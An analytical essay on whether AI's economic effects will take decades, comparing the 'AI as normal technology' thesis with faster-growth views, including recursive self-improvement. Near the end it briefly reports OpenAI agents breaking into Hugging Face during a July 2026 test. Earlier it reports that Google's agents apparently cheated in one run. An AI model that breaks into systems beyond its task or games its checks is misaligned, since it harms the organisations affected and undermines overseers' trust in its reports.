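Survey data from 2026 provide a rough check on Acemoglu's numbers. Workers estimated that AI assisted 6.3% of their working hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of all hours worked. For every 100 hours worked, the assisted work took 6.3 hours and would have taken 8.5 without AI, raising the total to about 102. AI was therefore helping with roughly 8% of all work and cutting the time that work took by 26%. The saving is almost exactly what Acemoglu assumed, but the share of work is already well above the 4.6% (20% × 23%) he expected after a decade.

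Productivity may not have already risen by more than he predicted, because people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Even if the 2.2% is accurate and workers put all the saved time into extra output, this would have added only about 0.6 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth since ChatGPT's release. An increase that small is hard to distinguish from the usual variation in national figures.

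Multiplying tasks by savings also assumes that firms can move the time they save to whatever work still limits their output. Human review did not keep pace at the software company that doubled its pull requests. Other firms may do better once they retrain staff or reassign work, but until then, a forecast that counts every saved hour as extra output will be too high.

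## The argument that AI's economic effects will take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy about as slowly as electricity did. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep AI under control as a tool, and that its large effects will take decades because every step between a new model and a changed economy is slow. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

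Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger, disagrees. He helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human abilities. His reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), appeared on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to parts of it that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

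### Four stages and four premises

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. Methods correspond to invention and products to innovation. Early adoption and adaptation are both parts of diffusion, in which users first learn the tool and then organisations, laws and customs change around it. The table is based on Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference.

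| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | large language models | benchmarks | researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | an AI code editor | trials of whether it helps people at work | capable models can be unreliable, and developers have to learn from use |
| Early adoption | individuals who make simple apps with AI | surveys | people need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
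| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | economic statistics | organisations, laws and customs have to change |

The argument has four premises:

- AI affects the economy when people use it, not when a laboratory develops it.
- Turning a capable model into a reliable product is slow, partly because developers have to learn from real use.
- People, organisations and laws change slowly, especially where errors are dangerous.
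- Better models do not remove these limits.

If all four are true, the economy will change gradually even if models improve fast. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect gradual change because a task tends to lose value once machines can do it cheaply, and people move to work that machines can't yet do. For example, if AI cut the price of translation by 99%, translation could become a tiny share of spending, and further improvements would then add almost nothing to growth.

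### Effects come from use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model has no effect unless people use it, and they accept that many readers find this part of their thesis "almost tautological". The point still matters because a model can be available to everyone and have little effect. Their example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI released them, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT choose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. The example also shows that a change in product design can sometimes remove a delay in adoption almost at once.

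Alexander objects that AI doesn't need many users to have large effects. The adopters who matter most in his scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can put a new model to work quickly, since its staff are skilled and few regulations stand in the way. He also thinks hours of use are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. (In April 2025, several news outlets reported that this might have happened with the new American tariffs, which the government denied.)

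This is consistent with the premise, because a company that uses its own model has deployed it. But it shows that the premise alone can't establish that the effects will be slow. Economy-wide productivity usually depends on many users, unless a few of them produce something that speeds up everyone else.

The premise is also less relevant to harm. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can prepare.

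### From a capable model to a reliable product

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think the score is very little evidence of whether it could practise law, because the exam mostly rewards recall of legal knowledge, at which language models excel. Testing whether a model can prepare a good court filing is much harder than testing whether it can sort legal requests by area of law, which has right answers. Yet automating court filings would change the profession far more. The exam is a better test of people, because someone who can recall that much law can usually also read a client's letter and notice what is missing, while a language model with the same recall may not be able to.

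A product also has to work nearly every time. An AI agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and never notices its mistakes will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To succeed 95% of the time, it would have to cut its error rate per step from 1% to about 0.05%. An agent that catches its own mistakes can do much better, but developers may not find out which mistakes it misses until people use it.

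Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is the self-driving car. Better cars could drive in more conditions and collect more data, which developers used to improve the cars further. This loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand the driving conditions in each round. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess through a similar loop in hours by playing against itself.

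Alexander points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some with only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. He thinks self-driving software took so long because it needed far more data than a person does, and that future AI may need less. He sees no reason why AI couldn't learn faster than people do.

He is right about learning, but a developer also has to show that the car is safe. Suppose human drivers have one serious crash per million miles. A system with the same crash rate would have a 5% chance of driving three million miles without a crash. The developer therefore needs about three million crash-free miles to be reasonably confident that the system is no worse than a person, however quickly it learned. Twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day would take about four years to drive that far. A thousand cars would take a month, but a city would be unwise to allow a thousand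 cars that nobody has shown to be safe. Teenagers can take a short test instead because examiners know how millions of earlier drivers drove after passing it.

Good simulations could shorten the wait, and many office tasks don't require this much proof because errors are easy to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that mistakes are serious enough to limit trial and error even in booking travel or answering customers. They also say that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm, and privacy concerns can stop firms from sharing it. Alexander replies that a more efficient learner could learn a lot from ChatGPT's several hundred million conversations a day. That might work for knowledge that people type into a chatbot, but not for what they never think to mention.

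The second premise is therefore strong where errors are dangerous or hard to detect and weaker elsewhere. The software study in which programmers wrote far more code but released only somewhat more also fits this premise, though human review also slowed them down.

### Institutions and dangerous errors

In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting what will happen to them or what they will do. Courts, for example, use such predictions to judge who might commit another crime. Most of the systems relied on regression, a statistical technique many decades old, and none used modern methods such as transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that diffusion in these fields is decades behind innovation, largely for safety reasons.

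A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why caution can be sensible. Epic, a medical software company, sold the tool to hospitals. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to repeat the doctor's diagnosis. That did not help doctors identify sepsis they had not yet diagnosed.

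The 50 systems are weaker evidence of a lag than they seem. If regression predicts new offences about as well as a transformer, and a judge can check how it works, a court has good reason to keep using regression. Similarly, a farmer with a small field could be right to do without a reaper.

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay for installation and train its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without any of that. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Because language models are general and can work somewhat like a human assistant, people fit them into their jobs without waiting for permission.

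In response, the guide cites a survey by the American Medical Association. A majority of doctors said they used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This is so far below the other survey's 76% that the two surveys probably used different questions or sampled different kinds of doctors.

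The disagreement matters less than it seems, because both sides describe doctors who use AI to check their own plans. This can prevent mistakes, but the hospital still needs about as many doctors for the same number of patients. To raise productivity much further, it would have to let AI do some of the doctors' work, and then liability, professional rules and medical device regulation would matter. Alexander makes a good case that individuals can adopt AI quickly, but individual adoption is not enough for a large economic effect.

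Companies that adopt AI aggressively don't always end up leading. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the self-driving companies Cruise and Uber took more risks than their rival Waymo. Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety contributed to both failures. A few examples don't prove a general rule, but a firm that can lose its licence after an accident has much more reason to be careful than an advertising agency does.

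Radiology is another case of slow change. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, though nobody seems to have identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI. If there is no such skill, the law, patients' trust or other parts of the job must be keeping radiologists employed. But AI may read scans less well in hospitals than in tests. Better models could fix that, but they would not by themselves change the law.

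### The dispute over how fast AI is spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They suggest that, by some measures, AI might be spreading much more slowly than personal computers did. That now looks unlikely if we count users, since the share of workers who use AI has grown about three times as fast as the share who used computers in the 1980s. It could still be true of how much work people do with AI, but nobody has comparable figures for hours of computer use.

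The guide also criticises a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, much faster than Facebook, Netflix and other services. Facebook was of little use until people's friends joined, and Netflix charged a subscription. A year later, ChatGPT apparently had only 200 million users. Two months is also hardly enough time for people to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet at home often waited years for cheaper computers, and many gained experience at work in the meantime. Now people can use a new AI tool on the day they hear of it, so they have to decide at once whether to adopt it.

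Spending on AI is rising unusually fast, and Alexander thinks spending may be the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users. This is a fair objection to the view that AI is a novelty. But firms can spend more on AI without changing how they work, and the share of organisations that credit AI with any profit did not rise between 2025 and 2026. The evidence so far suggests that early adoption has been fast but that organisations are adapting slowly.

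### Limits outside the model

The first three premises support slow effects from AI systems like today's. To conclude that the effects will take decades, Narayanan and Kapoor also need the fourth premise, that better models will not remove the obstacles. They argue in the guide that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so an AI that improves its own design can't overcome them. A model can't approve itself as a medical device or repeal a law that requires a doctor's signature, however capable it is.

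This is why they think people shouldn't judge their thesis by the latest model. Interest in the essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, which they found strange, because they had never claimed that AI would stop improving. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough shouldn't count against their thesis.

Alexander disagrees with them most about this premise. He expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and the resulting systems to be able to overcome the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement is close or that it would have this effect. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does begin improving itself.

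### Is the thesis testable?

Alexander complains that Narayanan and Kapoor give no dates or probabilities. He had to guess from one of their analogies that they expect AI to remain normal for another 50 to 100 years. A reader of their newsletter asked what could refute the thesis if diffusion can be slow or fast, and harms small or large, and still count as normal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the word "normal". It cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe a future where chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI.

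Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that their thesis is about causes. They do predict that the world in 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", but decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people and institutions could still bring about very different futures. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

The complaint is fair if the thesis says only that AI has effects when people use it, since nothing could refute that. The claim that transformation will take decades is testable in principle, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify how large an effect, by what date, would refute it. Others can supply those numbers. If AI had raised American output per hour by a fifth by 2035, for instance, the effect would have come within 13 years of ChatGPT's release, and "decades" would be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor also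 predict that AI will generally continue to spread slowly where errors have serious consequences. Hospital and court records could test that by showing which decisions people leave to AI.

Current economic statistics can't settle the matter. Kapoor and Narayanan write that the journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agrees with them about slow effects on jobs because economic growth is ordinary, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and pay are rising even in some jobs that seemed vulnerable. But Alexander could expect similar statistics at this stage, since in his scenario the largest effects come after AI has sped up its own development.

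### Forecasting against trained humans

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers beat people at chess because they calculate faster. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed matters less in most other tasks, and that in some of them people already do nearly as well as the randomness of the outcomes allows.

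A common measure of forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and no available information could improve on that estimate. The best possible forecast is then 30%, which scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 40% scores 0.22, only 0.01 worse. Nobody knows how close people are to the best achievable score for elections or wars, and better information can lower that score.

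AI forecasters have improved quickly. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that an AI system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on the ForecastBench test. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) still found its professional forecasters ahead of AI, but projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. According to the Hindustan Times, the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis in July suggested that AI had matched superforecasters. On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

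These results don't refute the prediction, because we would expect parity if people were already close to the limit. Winning a tournament is better evidence of superiority, but luck matters when hundreds of entrants compete. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such wins to exhibition results. The Cup also covers many subjects besides geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident in their prediction about teams of people with simple automated tools, and neither result clearly tests that prediction.

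The prediction still looks weaker than it did in 2025. If AI's scores stop improving near the human level, Narayanan and Kapoor will probably have been right about the limit, but if the scores keep improving, the prediction will fail. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best people at about 70%. He adds in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI is still unproven on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Answers to these questions would be more useful to a government or firm making a decision.

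### Persuasion and self-interest

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. AI changed people's agreement with British policies by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

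Asking people to donate a £1 bonus doesn't test whether AI can persuade them to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. A £1 bonus is an even weaker test. The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

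A proper test would be difficult, because researchers can't ethically persuade people to do themselves serious harm. Records of fraud might be better evidence, if investigators could compare how often AI and human swindlers succeed with similar victims.

The experiments weaken the reasoning behind the prediction. AI's replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and reply length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Speed therefore gave AI a large advantage in a task that Narayanan and Kapoor had contrasted with chess. They had allowed for minor human limitations such as impatience, but did not say how much they would allow for. A team of people with prepared text might also have narrowed the gap.

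If either prediction turned out to be wrong, that would do little to directly weaken the argument about diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor made the predictions to support their view that people can keep control of AI, and they wrote in 2026 that their case on jobs rests on the speed of diffusion. Even if an AI predicted elections better than anyone else, a firm would still have to work out what to do with the forecasts, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that this may be the real challenge.

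If AI could persuade managers and regulators to remove the obstacles to its use, some of the limits outside the model would no longer hold. The persuasion experiments don't show that it can. They tested single conversations with members of the public, who had little at stake, and most of the effect was gone within months.

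## Whether AI can shorten its own innovation and diffusion

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that sufficiently capable AI would join the economy as quickly as skilled immigrants, who can often start work soon after they arrive, without employers needing decades to reorganise first. If he is right, better models could remove delays that Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to people and institutions. It would also mean that AI has spread slowly so far mostly because it can't yet do most jobs.

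### AI as a new employee

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls slow diffusion "cope", or a comforting excuse. Companies hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to identify and a bad choice is costly. He argues that an AI worker should be easier to hire, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and the firm could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel estimates that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and that AI companies' revenue was about 10,000 times too low for AI to be doing comparable work.

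That was the gap in 2025, and it is shrinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap would close in a little over eight years. Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI can replace. If competing sellers charged $1,000 a year for work that used to cost $80,000 in wages, their revenue would be small even after AI had taken over the job.

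Patel's stronger evidence is about learning. A biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the same dinner called this a textbook problem and said it would be easy to train a model for it. But the model would have to fit the way her laboratory prepares slides, and her next small task would need another model. A human assistant could learn both tasks from a few explanations. Patel thinks it may take another five to ten years before AI can learn on the job as well as people do. He therefore agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will have modest effects in the near term, but for a different reason.

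The comparison with immigrants has limits, because immigrants join firms that already have contracts, managers and job descriptions designed for people. Even for immigrants, skill is not always enough, since a foreign surgeon usually has to repeat years of hospital training before practising in the United States. Copying a proven AI worker also copies its faults, so the same mistake could occur in a thousand offices on the same day.

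Immigrants also arrive gradually, which gives a country time to build offices and power stations. In the comments on *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a reader told Byrnes that shortages of chips and electricity could hold back a large AI workforce. Byrnes replied that designers can work around scarce parts, since brains show that sugar, water and oxygen are enough to build an intelligent machine. Another reader asked where the resources for so much growth would come from, and he answered that production also expands to meet the needs of a growing human population. These are good arguments that shortages would end eventually, but not that they would end quickly, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

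### Missing ability or slow diffusion

The fact that few firms let AI do whole jobs is compatible with both explanations. Several comparisons could help to tell them apart.

| Comparison | If AI lacks the ability | If diffusion is slow |
|---|---|---|
| The same model a year after release | Gains soon level off | Gains keep growing as firms reorganise |
| A better model in the same firms | Gains jump within weeks | Little changes at first |
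| New firms and old firms | Both leave the work to people | New firms give AI much more of it |
| Work that firms already buy from freelancers | Freelancers keep it | AI takes it over early, since little has to change |
| Firms that give AI a whole job | They soon give it back to people | They keep AI in the job |

In programming, which Patel excludes from his claim, there are signs that both the model's ability and the work around it matter. The gains of early Claude Code users on GitHub jumped when Anthropic released a better model, which points to ability. But at the software company that set a target for pull requests, AI raised output mainly in newer code and human review did not keep pace, which suggests that the work around the model mattered too.

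A third possibility is that a model is capable but nobody has built the right product. Programmers get much more from a model that can open their files and run tests than from the same model in a chat window. Accountants may be waiting for an equivalent tool. If so, the delay is in innovation rather than in invention or diffusion.

The explanations also overlap, because a model's abilities partly determine how much reorganisation it requires. A firm that uses AI today has to write down its procedures, connect its software and check the results. An AI that could learn by watching colleagues would need less of this complementary investment. Better models can therefore speed up diffusion, contrary to a strict reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. They can't, however, change a law that requires a human signature.

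### AI as a method of invention

AI could also speed up the research that produces new technologies. Baily and colleagues contrast the light bulb, whose boost to growth ends, with the electric dynamo, which keeps prompting new machines and ways of working, and the microscope, which makes research itself more efficient. They call the microscope an invention of a method of invention. They looked for signs of this in patents, companies' calls with investors and the topics people ask AI about, and considered whether AI improves observation, analysis, communication and organisation in research. They conclude that generative AI has the features of both a dynamo and a microscope.

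Baily and colleagues say that inventions like the microscope produce a sustained rise in productivity growth. The rise may still fade, because new ideas tend to become harder to find. Suppose technology improves by 1% a year, but only because research effort grows by 2% a year. If AI suddenly doubles what each researcher achieves, technology will at first improve by 2% a year. In a standard growth model, the rate then drifts back toward 1%, but it is still about 1.3% after 35 years, a longer period than most forecasts cover. Technology ends up about 41% more advanced than it would have been.

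Faster research mostly shortens the time to the next invention. Cowen points out that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the rate of drug approval would become the constraint. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test and approve. Discovering it ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 8.4, and discovering it instantly would save less than five more months.

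AI could also help with the eight years by choosing better drug candidates. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so better choices would produce more useful drugs from the same number of trials. AI could find patients and prepare the paperwork sooner, too. But researchers who want to know whether a drug extends life by five years have to wait about five years, or accept an earlier sign such as a shrinking tumour.

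### Building the complements

Many firms can't use AI fully until they have rebuilt their software, and AI can do some of that work. One example is porting, which means reproducing a program in another programming language or for another kind of computer. In 2026, AI agents reportedly ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, working through 535,496 lines of code in 11 days.

The port is impressive, but it was unusually well suited to AI because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and developers can find mistakes by running the same tests on both. A hospital that wants to connect its records to an AI system has no finished version to copy. Its staff first have to agree on who may see which records and what should happen when the AI and a doctor disagree. The 11 days also don't include the time users need before they trust a rewritten program with important work.

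Google made a similar claim in May 2026, when it announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues examined the claim in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026). The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google did not report how many attempts it took to write. An earlier run had failed because the agents seemed to cheat. Google didn't check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems available online, and it did not publish the code or the logs. Rabanser and colleagues still accept the result as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for a very long time without getting stuck.

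Judging such a demonstration requires knowing how much people contributed, how many attempts failed and whether the agents had an existing program to follow. The effect on diffusion also depends on how much of the delay comes from writing software. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to connect its records and 12 more to train its staff and get legal approval. If AI connects the records ten times faster, the total wait falls from 24 months to about 13, but even instant programming would cut it only to 12.

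### New firms and the speed of adoption

Citadel Securities, a trading firm, argued in early 2026 that people were confusing accelerating improvement in AI with accelerating adoption. AI might improve itself faster and faster, but adoption would still follow an S-curve and level off once integration became expensive, regulation arrived and the remaining users had less to gain.

Citadel is right that a technology that improves itself won't necessarily be adopted at an accelerating rate. Once a model is good enough for a task, further improvement may do little to help a firm retrain its staff. But adoption that follows an S-shaped curve can take anywhere from five to fifty years. If better models make AI cheaper to install or useful to more firms, adoption can happen faster and level off at a higher level.

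Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post that quotes Citadel's argument at length, adds that old firms don't all have to change. If firms that use AI well become much more productive, they can drive the others out of business. Surveys could then show that only a small proportion of workers rely heavily on AI, even if those workers' employers already have a large share of the market.

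How fast this happens depends on how much faster the new firms grow. If their growth rate exceeds that of other firms by a constant amount, their market share follows a logistic curve. Suppose they start with 1% of the market.

| New firms' lead in yearly growth | Years to reach half the market |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 46 |
| 30 percentage points | 15 |
| 100 percentage points | 4.6 |

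As computers spread in the United States, firms founded in 1978 or later took 20 years to reach 42% of payroll jobs. AI firms would need an exceptional lead to displace their rivals in five years. Displacement that fast is conceivable in software or advertising, where a firm can add customers without adding many staff or buildings.

The blog post describes an independent writer who used Claude to make better charts than New Zealand's official statistics agency ever had. She could attract the agency's readers, but she couldn't replace it, because the agency has the legal power to collect the data. Licences, buildings or local monopolies also protect hospitals, banks and power companies from newcomers. New firms are therefore most likely to shorten diffusion in industries that are already easy to enter.

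### AI companies as their own first users

AI companies have skilled staff, recent software and early access to the best models, so they should be among the fastest adopters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a progression from chatbots that supplied short snippets of code to agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article that discusses it, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the first version of Claude Code. Code merged per engineer has risen about eightfold since 2024.

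These figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and neither measures research progress. If writing code took up 40% of researchers' time and AI reduced that to nothing, they could do at most 1.67 times as much research in the same hours. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its 2026 models. Workers can misjudge the gain, as programmers in METR's earlier trial did when they thought AI had made them faster.

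The gains matter beyond these companies because better AI could help researchers make still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when such feedback would keep accelerating progress without any increase in human researchers or computing power. Their measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Progress sustains itself if:

return to research × rise in research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

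Research effort here combines people, computing power for experiments and the work of AI agents. The return to research is the growth rate of AI methods' efficiency divided by the growth rate of that effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about seven index points. For the feedback to sustain itself, each point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that each point has raised it by around 9% since coding agents were launched.

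AI methods would keep tripling in efficiency every year only if one year's improvement also tripled research effort. At 9% per point, a seven-point improvement would make research effort only about 1.9 times as large, so progress would slow without more people or computing power.

Even below the threshold for runaway growth, feedback from AI can more than double the effect of investment in research. On these figures, a 1% improvement from outside the loop, such as from hiring more researchers, leads to a further improvement of about 0.6%, then another of about 0.3%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%.

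The conclusion depends on how fast AI methods are improving, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that differ greatly. The table applies their formula to several of these estimates and leaves the other numbers unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. But if total research effort was growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold would be about 23%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and say that the gain per point has been rising. The calculation is weak evidence that self-sustaining progress hasn't begun, and is little help in predicting whether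 it will begin soon.

Rapid progress doesn't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the number of people each infected person infects. Improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. In the paper's simplest model, more productive researchers speed up progress without changing this number, so a company could advance very quickly while the feedback remained too weak to sustain itself.

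Some direct evidence suggests that AI still contributes little to hard research problems. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes a test of six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had already made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work. The AI models started from a highly optimised version and made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples in an orchard. People had already found most of the easy improvements in this contest, so the agents might do better on a newer problem.

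Even self-sustaining progress could stop early or fail to reach the wider economy. If training a model consists of two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one, the total cost can fall by at most half. AI might also become much better at problems with answers that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while improving little at managing a building site. Cunningham and colleagues call the first kind of capability narrow and the second broad. Narrow capabilities alone could speed up AI research without speeding up economic growth. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors say the evidence for such limits isn't overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

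### How much the slowest step limits growth

Cowen argues that human bottlenecks matter more as AI becomes more productive. In some kinds of work, the weakest contributor determines how good the result is, so once AI is better than the people it works with, improving it further adds little. Government, education and other less productive sectors also tend to become a larger share of the economy over time, and Cowen expects them to be slow to use AI well.

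A bottleneck can still leave room for very fast growth. Suppose AI makes half of all work ten times as productive and doesn't help with the other half, and that people want the products of both halves in fixed proportions. The same output then needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original labour, so the same workforce can produce 82% more. If that took ten years, it would add about 6% a year to growth, far more than in any of the forecasts based on tasks and savings. If AI helped with only a fifth of the work, the gain would be 22%, or about 2% a year. The work AI doesn't help with limits the size of the gain, but how quickly the gain arrives still depends on how fast firms adopt AI for everything else.

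In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) goes further and assumes that artificial general intelligence can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows, the economy then automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, leaving people at most some work that growth doesn't depend on. This answers Cowen for the long run, but Restrepo doesn't say when the long run begins. He also assumes that AI will have the broad abilities Patel thinks it still lacks.

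Trust and liability may be harder to automate than the work itself. Insurers need a record of losses before they can price the risk of an AI accountant, and a hospital needs someone to answer for a wrong diagnosis. If a very capable AI rarely made mistakes, its developer could promise to pay for them, and customers would have less reason to wait. But the developer would first need evidence that mistakes were rare, and for serious errors this can take many cases. Self-driving cars, for example, have to be driven many miles to show that serious crashes are rare.

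Better models can greatly shorten some delays, particularly those caused by programming, training and a lack of skilled staff. They do less to shorten delays from waiting for trial results, building factories or changing laws. Many industries face both kinds of delay, and AI's effects will probably arrive at very different times in advertising and in medicine.

### Effects that don't wait for diffusion

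Some harms need only one capable user, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept for misuse. A criminal who uses AI to break into a company doesn't have to retrain a workforce or get a regulator's approval, and may need little more than a computer. Some other attacks have bottlenecks of their own. Making a biological weapon, for example, still requires materials and laboratory work.

An AI system can also cause harm without anyone intending to misuse it. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. No ordinary business had adopted those agents, so adoption surveys would have given no warning. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* uses this incident and two others, including a breach of an Australian government health portal,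 to argue that such events could go unreported.

Thompson thinks AI's risks may justify extraordinary government action, such as restrictions on which models companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions are burdensome and hard to maintain. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months, whereas nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is difficult to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means spreading defences throughout society.

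Resilience, however, depends on diffusion. Suppose AI finds a serious flaw in software that 1,000 hospitals use. An attacker needs only one hospital that hasn't fixed it, so defenders have to reach them all. If 90% install the repair within a month, 100 are still exposed. Early access to new models can give defenders a head start, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could help provide it. But the shortages of staff, money and attention that delay AI's benefits in hospitals also delay hospitals' defences.
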